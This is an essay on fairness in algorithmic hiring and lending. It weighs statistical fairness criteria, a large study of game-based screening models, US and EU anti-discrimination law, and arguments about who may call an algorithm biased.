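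Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) argue in *Proceed with Caution* that equal scores may not represent like cases. They imagine a mortgage lender whose algorithm accurately predicts who will repay. A single mother is a high risk because she had no affordable childcare and has gaps in her career. Another applicant is an equally high risk but has suffered no comparable injustice. The algorithm treats them alike. They consider the injustice behind the mother's score a morally relevant difference, and argue that a procedure that ignores it fails to treat like cases alike.

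Their argument explains why someone might reject equal treatment of equal records without rejecting fairness, but it doesn't show what the different treatment should be. A loan that the mother can't repay could cost her the house, so a public guarantee or cheaper childcare might help her more. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions may often be better than adjusting an algorithm. Giving Maria the job doesn't carry the same risk as the loan, because by assumption she can do it as well as Daniel can.

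The argument also concerns what happened to a particular person, and sex or race is only rough evidence of that. Daniel may have grown up in poverty and Maria in comfort. An employer who wants to consider obstacles could ask both candidates about them. If Maria reached the same level with less help, that might show greater ability, in which case she is the better candidate and needs no preference.

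Daniel's strongest objection is that he would lose the job because of his sex, which fits the generic definition of discrimination even if the purpose is good. He can say that his claim to the job is equal to Maria's and that a lottery would respect it. Over 100 such ties, men would get about 50 jobs under a lottery and none under a consistent preference for women. Defenders of the preference can answer that men in the trade have had more than their share of chances, but most of those chances went to men other than Daniel.

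How precisely an employer compares candidates also matters. An employer who treats every score from 80 to 85 as equal will use the preference often, and will sometimes choose a candidate who scored 80 over one who scored 85. Restricting the preference to candidates of "equal merit" is a meaningful limit only if the employer decides in advance how close scores must be to count as equal, and can justify that margin by how precise the scores are.

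The law allows some preferences but restricts them. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld a California agency's promotion of a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft jobs, and the agency had adopted a plan to correct the imbalance. The Court has since become less receptive to such preferences. *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) rejected the use of race in university admissions, and *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) held that members of majority groups don't need extra evidence to prove discrimination at work. Wang and colleagues see the Harvard case as part of a trend towards ignoring group differences, but argue that it doesn't necessarily prohibit algorithms that take account of them.

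In *Kalanke* (1995), the European Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women where they were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that let selectors choose a man for reasons specific to him. A model that always picks the woman when two candidates are equally qualified looks more like the rule the court rejected in *Kalanke*.

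Both sides are arguing about a policy that somebody has chosen. An employer can announce a preference, limit it, defend it to Daniel and end it when women are no longer rare in the trade. None of this is true of the lean that Bhargava and colleagues found, and people hiring with such a model may not even know about it. Someone who supports preferences at equal merit therefore still has good reason to want models not to apply them unasked.

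### Whether a true average may count against an individual

Statistical discrimination means using a real difference between groups to predict something about a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who fires a woman because women of her age are more likely to be absent after a pregnancy. He may have nothing against women and may be right about the average, but he still discriminates on grounds of sex.

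The economist Edmund Phelps showed in 1972 why an employer without prejudice might judge applicants partly by their group's average. Suppose a test measures ability imperfectly, with a reliability r between 0 and 1. The best estimate of an applicant's ability is r × (own score) + (1 − r) × (group average). If r is 0.8 and two applicants both score 75, the one from a group that averages 70 gets an estimate of 74, and the one from a group that averages 60 gets 72. The 2-point gap comes entirely from how other people did. If r were 0.95, the gap would shrink to half a point. So an employer who wants accuracy can often get it from a better test instead of the group average.

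That option isn't always available, and all prediction generalises from other people to some extent. The case against using group averages therefore needs more than the fact that they cause errors. One further reason is that the practice repeatedly harms the same people. If every employer in a city deducts 2 points from applicants in the lower-scoring group, a good applicant from that group may lose job after job, and can do nothing about the average.

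Another reason is that the average may result from injustice. In the mortgage example, someone's address may predict default because officials and lenders deprived the district of money. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach point out that such a prediction stays accurate for as long as the injustice continues. A test of accuracy would therefore not reveal the problem. Refusing the loans may also help the injustice continue.

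Doctors also use group averages, but usually to benefit the patient. A woman who gets 5 milligrams of zolpidem because of her sex has the same interest in a safe dose as a man, and her doctor can raise the dose if it is too low. An applicant who loses 2 points because of a group average gains nothing, and the employer may never find out that she was better than the estimate. The kidney formula shows that good intentions aren't enough. Using an average against someone needs a much stronger justification than using it to help meet her needs, and in employment, women's higher average rate of absence is not a strong enough reason to mark a woman down.

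Courts have sometimes taken a similar view. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the employer required women to pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful even though the generalisation was true, because many women don't outlive the average man. The EU's Court of Justice ended different insurance premiums for men and women in *Test-Achats* (2011). When everyone pays the same into a pension, men on average subsidise women, but the courts in effect decided that this was fairer than charging a woman more because other women live longer.

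A language model should treat describing a group differently from making a decision about one of its members. If a user asks whether women take more parental leave than men, the model should give the figures, but it shouldn't use them to place Maria lower when an employer asks it to rank candidates.

### Generated people and scenes

When a user asks for a picture of a nurse or a story about an engineer, there is often no individual to treat fairly and no fact to get right. These requests resemble the correlation benchmarks, which Wang and colleagues consider too underspecified to measure difference awareness. Suppose nine in ten nurses in a country are women. A hundred pictures of nurses could show 90 women, to match reality, or 50, to represent the sexes equally. They could also follow an ideal, such as the proportion there would be if people felt no pressure to choose a job by sex, but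 nobody knows that proportion.

To match reality, a developer must choose which country and decade to match, because the proportion of women among nurses varies. A model can also exaggerate that proportion. If it always draws the most likely nurse, all 100 pictures will show women. Showing equal numbers of men and women avoids this and may weaken a stereotype, but it would be misleading in a report about who works in hospitals. Depicting an ideal is legitimate in a recruitment poster, where everyone understands that the hospital is showing whom it hopes to attract.

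Applying one of these standards to every request can produce wrong results. In February 2024, users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and some of the results showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Variety is a reasonable default for "a doctor", who could be anyone, but a request for German soldiers in 1943 already specifies most of what the picture should show.

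Other requests are less clear. Wang and colleagues count it as a failure that Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. He would be a poor choice for a realistic film, but a theatre director may cast across race on purpose. The right answer depends on what the user is making, which the model can ask about.

A model can also offer alternatives. The Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, and Google Translate has offered both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor". An image generator can show four different doctors and let the user pick. Letting the user pick doesn't work when software illustrates thousands of pages without anyone looking at each picture. Somebody then has to decide each group's share of the pictures in advance, and readers can judge that decision only if they know whether the pictures are meant to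 show the workforce as it is.

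## Equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups

A matched-pair test compares two versions of one application. An evaluator can also compare whole groups of real applicants and require one of several figures to be the same in each group. The selection rate is the share of a group's members who receive the favourable outcome. The error rates are the share of qualified members whom the model rejects and the share of unqualified members whom it accepts. The predictive value is the share of selected people who are qualified.

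Suppose groups A and B each send 100 applicants. A has 50 qualified members and B has 20. In both groups, the model accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. It accepts 40 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants from A, and 16 of each from B. The error rates are equal, so a qualified applicant has a one-in-five chance of rejection in either group. But the selection rates are 50% for A and 32% for B, and the predictive values, meaning the share of accepted applicants who are qualified, are 80% for A and 50% for B.

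American regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The ratio here is 32 to 50, or 0.64, so the model fails. The employer could reach 0.8 by accepting eight more people from B, but only four of the 68 people it rejected from B are qualified, so at least half of the extra eight would be unqualified. It could also reach 0.8 by rejecting ten more people from A, but that would help nobody in B.

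### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict is easiest to see in odds. Qualified and unqualified people are equally common in A, so the odds that a member is qualified are 1 to 1. In B they are 1 to 4. In both groups, the model accepts qualified people at four times the rate of unqualified people, so the odds are four times as high among those it accepts. They become 4 to 1 in A and 1 to 1 in B, which means that 80% of the people accepted from A are qualified, compared with 50% of those accepted from B.

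Let b be the share of a group that is qualified, t the share of its qualified members whom the model accepts, and f the share of its unqualified members whom it accepts. The predictive value, which is the share of accepted people who are qualified, is tb / (tb + f(1 − b)). If two groups have the same t and f but a different b, their predictive values differ unless the model never accepts an unqualified person (f = 0). If we also require rejected people to be equally likely to be unqualified in both groups, the model must accept every qualified person (t = 100%) and therefore make no mistakes.

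A model that made no mistakes would still have unequal selection rates, accepting 50 people from A and 20 from B, a ratio of 0.4. The imperfect model does better on the four-fifths rule because its mistakes bring the groups' selection rates closer together. A group's selection rate is tb + f(1 − b), where b is the share of the group that is qualified, and t and f are the shares of qualified and unqualified people the model accepts. When b differs between groups, equal error rates give equal selection rates only if t equals f, which means the model accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often, as a lottery would.

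All of this also applies to human interviewers, who would get the same figures if they made the same decisions. It also means that when an evaluator finds one criterion violated, the violation may only reflect that another criterion is met.

### Coins in two rooms

Equal selection rates can be checked without knowing who is qualified, which is a great practical advantage. If B seemed to have only 20 qualified members because supervisors' ratings were biased, B's low selection rate would still be visible, while error rates calculated from those ratings would look equal. But if the difference in qualifications is real, equal selection rates require the employer to pass over better applicants. An employer could also meet the criterion by choosing carefully within A and at random within B, which would insult the qualified members of B.

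Equal error rates address that complaint. A qualified member of B can argue that she should have the same chance as equally qualified members of A. This is close to the standard of merit, which is why many people find the criterion attractive.

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that a procedure can have unequal error rates across groups and still be perfectly fair. He imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads and are assigned at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads for everyone whose coin is more likely than not to land heads. It uses the best possible evidence about each person and ignores which room they are in.

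Suppose the first room has 12 people whose coins have a 75% chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5% chance. The second has 10 people with a 60% chance and 10 with a 40% chance. If the coins land as expected, ten people in each room get heads. The algorithm predicts heads for everyone whose chance is above 50%. In the first room, it predicts heads for 12 people and is right for 9 of them. In the second, it predicts heads for 10 and is right for 6. It identifies 90% of the people who get heads in the first room and 60% in the second. The selection rates are 60% and 50%, and the predictive values are 75% and 60%. The algorithm fails all the criteria, although the same share of people get heads in both rooms.

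Hedden's coin example does not rule out a related criterion, calibration, which requires that among people with the same score, the same share turn out to have the trait in every group. In the example, people with 60% coins get heads 60% of the time in either room. Hedden concludes that calibration is the only criterion of this kind that might be necessary for fairness.

The coin example is a convincing warning against treating every gap as proof of unfairness. It is less helpful for judging hiring, because no employer has exact labels for applicants. Predictions are worse in the second room because its coins are harder to predict, but a hiring model might do worse for women because employers have promoted few of them and so have little evidence about which women succeed. In that case the women have a complaint, and unequal error rates may be the first sign of it.

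### Whether equal predictive value is enough

Hinsch (2026) defends a single criterion in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, arguing that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups. He previously favoured equal error rates but now considers that a mistake.

His main argument is that an error rate depends on information nobody has when a decision is made. It is calculated among people who are in fact qualified, or among people who in fact aren't. To use it for a particular applicant, we would have to know already whether she is qualified, and then we wouldn't need a prediction. We do know how the model has classified her, and sound reasoning about probabilities should use all the available evidence, so we should rely on the predictive value, which takes that classification into account, rather than the error rate.

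Hinsch considers an airline passenger who knows he isn't carrying a bomb. The passenger can therefore work out his risk of a false alarm from the error rate for innocent people. The security staff don't know he is innocent, so they must estimate the risk differently. Hinsch sees no general reason why the staff should act on what the passenger knows about himself.

That seems right about the guards, but an evaluator can look back at past cases in which the facts eventually came out. She can then compare how often the system stopped innocent people from each group, without having to take any passenger's word. The same goes for a hiring model, at least if the employer can find out how good the rejected applicants were.

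Hinsch also points out that unequal error rates might come from a poor model or from a real difference between the groups, and that one has to look at the predictive values to tell which. He worries that if regulators accept several incompatible criteria, companies will choose whichever suits them commercially, which he calls "fairness shopping".

He uses "positive" for people marked out for a disadvantage. In hiring, these are the people the model rejects, so his criterion concerns how many of them are unqualified. The table shows the original model and a stricter one for B.

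| | Group A | Group B, original model | Group B, stricter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% | 5% |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those rejected who are unqualified | 80% | 94% | 83% |

On this measure, the original model is unfair to A. Among the people it rejects, one in five from A is qualified, compared with about one in seventeen from B. These rates differ only because A has more qualified people to reject.

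With the stricter model for B, the predictive values are equal for accepted applicants and nearly equal for rejected ones, and Hinsch allows a range of tolerable differences. Yet this model rejects 80% of the qualified members of B and only 20% of those in A. It is hard to believe that this procedure treats applicants from the two groups equally. Equal predictive value may be a good test of whether a score means the same thing for everyone, but it doesn't seem sufficient to test whether a procedure is fair.

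Hinsch could still object to the stricter model, because he says unequal error rates can raise questions of distributive justice, which he separates from procedural fairness. He requires burdens to be proportionate, and notes that a low credit rating caused by frequent moves may hurt a poor person far more than a well-paid professional. He also requires the overall distribution to be just. Since senior managers make decisions that affect everyone, he thinks groups have some claim to be represented among them even if every promotion was fair. But calling the problem distributive changes who has to solve it. Hinsch expects much of the solution to come from politics and redistribution, while a qualified member of B who loses out because of the stricter model seems to have a complaint against the employer.

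Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach reject the division itself. In their mortgage example, all the error rates and predictive values can be acceptable, because these measures only compare predictions with outcomes that injustice has already shaped. They therefore deny that accuracy makes a system procedurally just. Their alternative, "Wide Procedural Justice", requires decision-makers to consider how injustice has made people more or less alike, and to examine a model's output critically before acting on it.

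For groups A and B, this means asking why B has only 20 qualified members. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach are right that calculations on the model's decisions cannot answer that. But an employer who learns that bad schools explain the difference still has to choose whom to hire, and needs to know whether the scores are reliable.

### Four million applications

Researchers can rarely calculate all these figures from real hiring data. The largest study so far, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), measured only selection rates. It covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, supplied all the screening models.

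Pymetrics screened applicants with models that assessed their play in online games, not with language models. The games were meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of people chosen at random from its database. The model then recommended applicants whose play was similar enough to the employees'. On average, a model didn't recommend 41.8% of applications, and the researchers think employers were very likely to reject those.

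Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications and found recommendation rates of 58.3% for White applicants, 56.8% for Hispanic applicants, 53.3% for Asian applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between Black and White applicants, is 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had reported similar results earlier.

The results differed when they examined each position separately. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. By this measure, 10.6% of positions had adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people, respectively. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most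 successful group in each of these positions, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains how pooling can hide such gaps. Suppose a tool recommends 70 of 100 Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30 of 100 for finance jobs, and 50 of 100 White applicants for each. Both groups get 100 recommendations out of 200, but the recommendation rate for Black applicants in finance is only 0.6 times the rate for White applicants. In the actual data, pooling seems to have hidden large gaps in some positions by combining them with small gaps in many others. Gaps in opposite directions were probably not the main reason, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on White applicants. Pooled rates also depend on which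 jobs people apply for, because a group that mostly applies for jobs with high recommendation rates will look successful overall.

A hiring tool that treats warehouse workers well doesn't help someone applying for a job in finance, so it makes more sense to measure each position separately. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its official example calculation appears to combine data from different jobs and even different employers. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to keep these data separate.

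The gaps appeared even though the games didn't mention race and pymetrics tried to remove such differences from every model, which is further evidence that ignoring a trait doesn't guarantee equal results. The gaps don't establish that the models were unfair by the other criteria, because the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were and so couldn't calculate error rates or predictive values. Roughly 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race, and the researchers didn't count positions where too few had. For both reasons, they expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact.

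They also followed individuals from one employer to another. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% that the average rejection rate would imply if the decisions had been independent. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received none. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to reduce their risk of being rejected by every employer to below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

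This matters to anyone who thinks, as Hinsch does, that a prejudiced employer does much less harm when applicants have many others to apply to. But the figures don't show how much of the pattern comes from employers sharing a supplier. Bommasani and colleagues compared their data with the 83,000 invented applications of Kline, Rose and Walters, where rejections by several firms were about as common as chance would predict. Those résumés were designed to be equally appealing, but real applicants differ in ability, so some would be rejected repeatedly even if every employer judged them separately and well. However, at least 52 of the 495 models in the simulation recommended each of the 939 applicants, so none was unsuitable everywhere.

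### Title VII and business necessity

In American employment law, a gap in selection rates between groups raises the question of whether the selection method is justified. The main statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required applicants for certain jobs to have a high-school diploma or pass an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even if the company did not intend to discriminate.

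A disparate-impact case now has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The four-fifths rule applies to the first step. Under the Uniform Guidelines, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, an employer whose test has adverse impact is expected to validate it, for example by showing that scores correlate with job performance.

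So the employer in the example, with its ratio of 0.64, has not necessarily broken the law. Its model accepts qualified people four times as often as unqualified ones, which is good evidence that it measures something relevant. A rejected member of B would then need to find an equally useful model that rejected fewer people from B.

Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 rejected disparate-impact liability on the ground that it creates, in words quoted by the Justice Department, "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination when groups' results differ in certain circumstances. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the order led the department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the theory.

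In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026), the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. The office reasoned that nearly every hiring method affects some group more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit will adjust the results until the selection rates look acceptable. Its chief example is the New Haven firefighters' exam.

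On the office's reading, group results matter only for exposing hidden intentional discrimination. The office points out that Duke Power had kept its jobs segregated and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Under this reading, employers would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Applicants would have to prove both that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.

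The pressure the Office of Legal Counsel describes is real. An employer determined to get from 0.64 to 0.8 can do it only by accepting less qualified people from B or rejecting more people from A. But Title VII doesn't require 0.8, and an employer who can easily defend a good test has little reason to manipulate the results. The strength of the pressure therefore depends on how hard a test is to defend. The office objects that the guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of validation study. That supports simplifying validation, but it doesn't obviously support accepting any test that is merely rational.

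Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) writes that the legal question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" This question suits software better than a search for hidden motives, because an employer who buys a screening model may not know how it affects different groups, and pymetrics was trying to prevent gaps between them. If liability depends on likely intent, applicants in these situations will seldom have a case, even if the model measures nothing useful.

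The opinion did not change the statute. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible. The EEOC's enforcement plan of June 2026, however, gives priority to disparate treatment, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Uniform Guidelines were still in effect that month. By October, a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

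The EEOC also plans to abolish the annual report in which larger employers count their staff by race and sex, according to another article in the National Law Review. Regulators would then have less evidence of unequal results. The federal government may see testing a model for adverse impact as a first step toward making decisions by race, but employers that don't test are exposed to private claims.

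### Indirect discrimination in the European Union

EU law has no four-fifths rule. Its equality directives prohibit an apparently neutral rule or practice that puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Germany's 2006 equal treatment act, which Hinsch quotes, uses much the same test. To meet this test, an employer must show more than the rational purpose that would satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel.

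*Stealing Bread and Sleeping Beneath Bridges* objects to the phrase "apparently neutral" because it would also cover a minister who publicly promises equal treatment to all asylum seekers while secretly ordering officials to reject Tamils, which is plainly direct discrimination. Its example of indirect discrimination is an employer who prefers applicants unlikely to take parental leave. The employer applies this preference to everyone, but women have worse chances because they take most of the leave. A model that marked applicants down for signs of family responsibilities would raise the same issue, and the employer would have to show that it needed such a model.

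The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that make or use high-risk systems, including software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest. The separate ban on indirect discrimination already covers employers who use a model. The Act doesn't say which group criterion a system must meet, so Hinsch fears that companies will certify themselves by whichever one is convenient.

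### From yes-or-no decisions to free text

The group criteria were designed for decisions with two outcomes, and they apply to a language model's text when it contains such a decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women who are having heart attacks describe their symptoms to a chatbot, and it tells 90 of the men and 80 of the women to call an ambulance. The error rates are 10% for men and 20% for women. An evaluator can also calculate the predictive value, the share of people told to call an ambulance who needed one. Selection rates among all users need not be equal, because men and women may not have heart attacks equally often.

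The four-fifths rule would miss this disparity. The ratio of 80 to 90 is 0.89, which passes, yet women are twice as likely to get the dangerous answer. When success is common, the ratio of success rates can be close to 1 even if one group fails much more often, so for ordinary questions and answers it is better to compare failure rates.

Other text doesn't divide naturally into two categories. If a tester scores reference letters for warmth from 0 to 10, the tester has to choose a cut-off for "warm", and that choice can determine the result. Suppose every letter for one group scores 6, while half the letters for another score 2 and half score 10. Both groups average 6. All of the first group's letters count as warm with a cut-off of 5, but none do with a cut-off of 7. Half of the second group's letters count as warm in both cases. A tester should therefore report the whole spread of scores.

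Error rates and predictive values also require a correct answer to check the text against. Medical advice and legal information usually have one. A reference letter can be only partly checked this way, because the candidate's record limits what an honest writer can say but doesn't determine the tone. Matched pairs are more useful for letters because the tester can give both candidates the same record. Error rates and predictive values don't apply to a short story about a nurse, because it involves no selection and no qualified candidates.

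Pooling results can hide unequal treatment under all of these measures. A chatbot could serve two groups equally well on average while giving one of them worse legal advice and the other worse medical advice, and the equal average wouldn't help a user with a legal problem. Someone also has to classify thousands of answers as good or bad, often using another language model. If that model tends to mark down answers written in a particular dialect, the measured gap may come from the grading rather than the chatbot.

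## Who may decide which standard counts as neutral

Regulators, companies and campaigners often pick one standard of equal treatment and expect others to meet it. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (*Bioethics*, 2025) argues that they frequently have no right to do so. It says that calling an algorithm biased means demanding that someone fix it, limit its use or compensate the people it harms. People with power may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably reject it, a condition called public justification. But most accounts of bias assume that inequality is unjust in itself and that anyone who contributes to an injustice does wrong. The paper argues that people can reasonably reject both assumptions, so nobody may use power to impose these accounts.

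The article opens with a bank whose algorithm approves fewer loans for members of an ethnic minority, B, than for the majority. The gap disappears among people with the same income, assets, education and credit history. Members of B do worse on these measures because they face discrimination in education, housing and work, so they are less likely to repay. The refusals then add to the racial gap in wealth. The algorithm will seem unbiased to someone who judges it by its accuracy, but very biased to someone who judges it by its effect on wealth. If a financial regulator officially calls it biased, the bank will understand that it has to change its lending.

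### Charges, demands and power

According to the article, using "biased" as a neutral description wouldn't avoid the demand, because listeners would still hear an accusation. If they stopped hearing one, a useful social norm against discrimination would weaken.

That seems right about the word, but it makes the restriction milder than it first appears. An auditor could still publish the bank's approval rates for each group and add that the gap disappears among people with the same finances. The argument only counts against calling the bank biased, and readers can draw that conclusion themselves.

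The need for public justification extends beyond law to official guidelines, ethics committees, campaigns and even someone who harangues a technology executive in a restaurant about her company's algorithm. It doesn't cover a philosophy seminar, or an executive who decides that her own company's algorithm is too biased to release. Some criticism only reminds people of what they would accept if they reasoned better or knew more. But if the executive would still disagree after flawless reasoning, the critic is imposing his will on her and treating her as someone he may push around. The article holds that this is wrong even when the critic is right, which is why public justification is needed.

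Disagreement counts as reasonable only if both sides are rational, would still disagree after reasoning perfectly, have equally good evidence and are adequately motivated by morality. The article uses this strict definition so that governments can still act. For example, they may teach evolution and impose some vaccine mandates, because opponents must have made a mistake or lack some evidence.

Nobody can observe flawless reasoning, however. Egalitarians and libertarians each tend to think the other side has made a mistake, and they cannot use the test to find out whether it has. Philosophers also disagree about public justification itself, so if it is wrong to press a contested moral view on a regulator, it may be wrong to press the public justification requirement. A defender can reply that the article is scholarship, which the requirement mostly exempts, but then a regulator who rejects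 the requirement has no reason to obey it.

A weightier objection is that the argument requires the regulator to justify its power over the bank, but doesn't require the bank to justify its own great power over applicants. An applicant who can't buy a home has to live with the bank's standard as surely as the bank would have to live with the regulator's. This is true even if, as a defender could say, refusing a loan isn't a demand because the bank orders nobody to do anything.

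### When every theory of justice agrees

The article's medical cases show what a permissible charge of bias would look like. Trained graders detect 90% of serious cases of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, among patients who attend screening. A new algorithm detects 97% among members of ethnic group M and 100% among everyone else. If each group had 100 serious cases, the graders would refer 90 patients from each to a specialist, and the algorithm would refer 97 from M and 100 from the other group. Both groups would gain, but a gap of three patients would open between them.

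Strict egalitarians would forbid the algorithm because it increases inequality. Moderate egalitarians would allow it but hold that it is still flawed and that there is a duty to improve it. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, can accept the gap because group M gains too. Sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and 97% is plausibly enough. Classical liberals, who support a basic safety net, and libertarians, who object only to distributions that result from force, theft or fraud, may find nothing wrong with it. If even one of these permissive theories is reasonable, officials and campaigners are not entitled to call the algorithm biased.

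Now suppose the algorithm detects only 89% of cases in group M and still detects 100% in the other group, so one patient in every hundred from M loses a referral that the graders would have made. A charge of bias would then be permissible, because all of the theories give grounds for objecting, though for different reasons. Sufficientarians and classical liberals can say that members of M get less than an acceptable minimum. Libertarians can say that patients legitimately expect the usual standard of care, so a doctor who provides less is deceiving them. Even a utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, would object, because the hospital could keep the graders for M, detecting 90% of cases, and use the algorithm for everyone else, detecting 100%.

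Evaluators can usefully compare a model with the service it replaces. If a chatbot replaces a telephone helpline and gives speakers of one dialect worse advice than the helpline did, people can object without agreeing about equality. But this minimum standard depends on how good the existing service is. If the accepted standard of care had been 80%, an algorithm that detected 81% of cases in M and 100% elsewhere would have met it, and the article's argument would have allowed a gap of 19 patients in every hundred.

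In a more complicated version, members of M make up at least 20% of people with diabetes but only 7.3% of referrals. Employers discriminate against them, so many do insecure gig work and can't afford time off for screening. The better algorithm, which detects 97% of cases in M, lowers the group's share of referrals to 7.1%, even though more of its members get treatment. For every 1,000 patients the graders refer, 73 are from M. Among the same people screened, the algorithm would refer about 1,109, including 79 from M.

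The article argues that even if the resulting distribution is unjust, people can reasonably deny that the doctors have done anything wrong, because a diagnostic tool can't be expected to fix workplace discrimination. It compares the doctors to Taylor Swift, who is white and conventionally good-looking and probably owes some of her success to prejudice against people who aren't. Her ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities, but it is hard to believe she shouldn't sell tickets. The comparison works well for the doctors but less well for a bank or an employer, which decides directly who gets the money or the job.

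These cases lead to a definition with three conditions. An algorithm is biased against a group only if it is less accurate for that group, if using it is unjust even by the most permissive reasonable theory of justice, and if nobody could reasonably deny that its users are neglecting their responsibilities.

### The least demanding theory wins

Under this definition, the bank's algorithm is probably not biased. If its predictions are as accurate for B as for everyone else, it does not meet the definition's accuracy condition for bias, and questions of justice never arise. So in the article's opening case, a preference for accuracy decides whether the algorithm is biased before public justification plays any role.

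The accuracy condition also seems to miss some obvious bias. Suppose everyone has an 80% chance of repaying a loan, but an algorithm estimates 70% for members of group B and 90% for the majority. Each estimate is 10 points off. The article measures accuracy by the distance between estimate and reality, so the algorithm is equally accurate for both groups and can't count as biased, even though it will refuse B's members for no good reason. Elsewhere the article calls an algorithm "clearly biased" if it rejects a Black applicant and accepts a White one with the same risk profile. To be consistent, the condition would have to account for the direction of errors as well as their size.

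A more general worry is that the rule favours existing inequality. Where theories of justice disagree, the most permissive reasonable one prevails, so a disputed inequality stays in place until everybody objects to it. The article answers that libertarians are less permissive than people suppose. They can object to wealth that came from slavery or from laws that kept Black people out of markets. They can also object to any inequality in how a state hands out tax money, since they think the state took that money by force. They can object to employers whose tests exclude a group without measuring competence, because these employers waste their shareholders' money.

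These answers make the worry less serious. If the law once barred B's members from buying houses, even a libertarian might agree that today's wealth gap is unjust. But the bank could still escape the charge, because someone could reasonably say that repairing the gap is the government's job. In disputed cases the rule usually preserves inequality, though that isn't its aim.

Much also depends on which theories count as reasonable. The article excludes libertarians who see nothing wrong with refusing to hire Black people, because it holds that they have no good answer to the accounts of discrimination based on harm and disrespect. The exclusion is plausible, but it shows that whoever decides which theories are reasonable largely decides what counts as bias. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, also asks for public justification but, following John Rawls,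 treats it as one of several egalitarian norms that apply to AI systems which shape society's main institutions.

Merit is as open to objection as equality under this rule. Libertarians think an owner may hire a nephew over a stronger applicant, and Iris Marion Young doubted that most jobs have a neutral measure of performance. If those positions are reasonable, an agency may not demand that every firm choose the best qualified applicant. It may still enforce a narrower standard that merit's defenders and most of its critics accept, which is that selectors may not reject people out of contempt for their race or sex. Someone who rejects group equality as too controversial to impose therefore can't claim that merit is undisputed.

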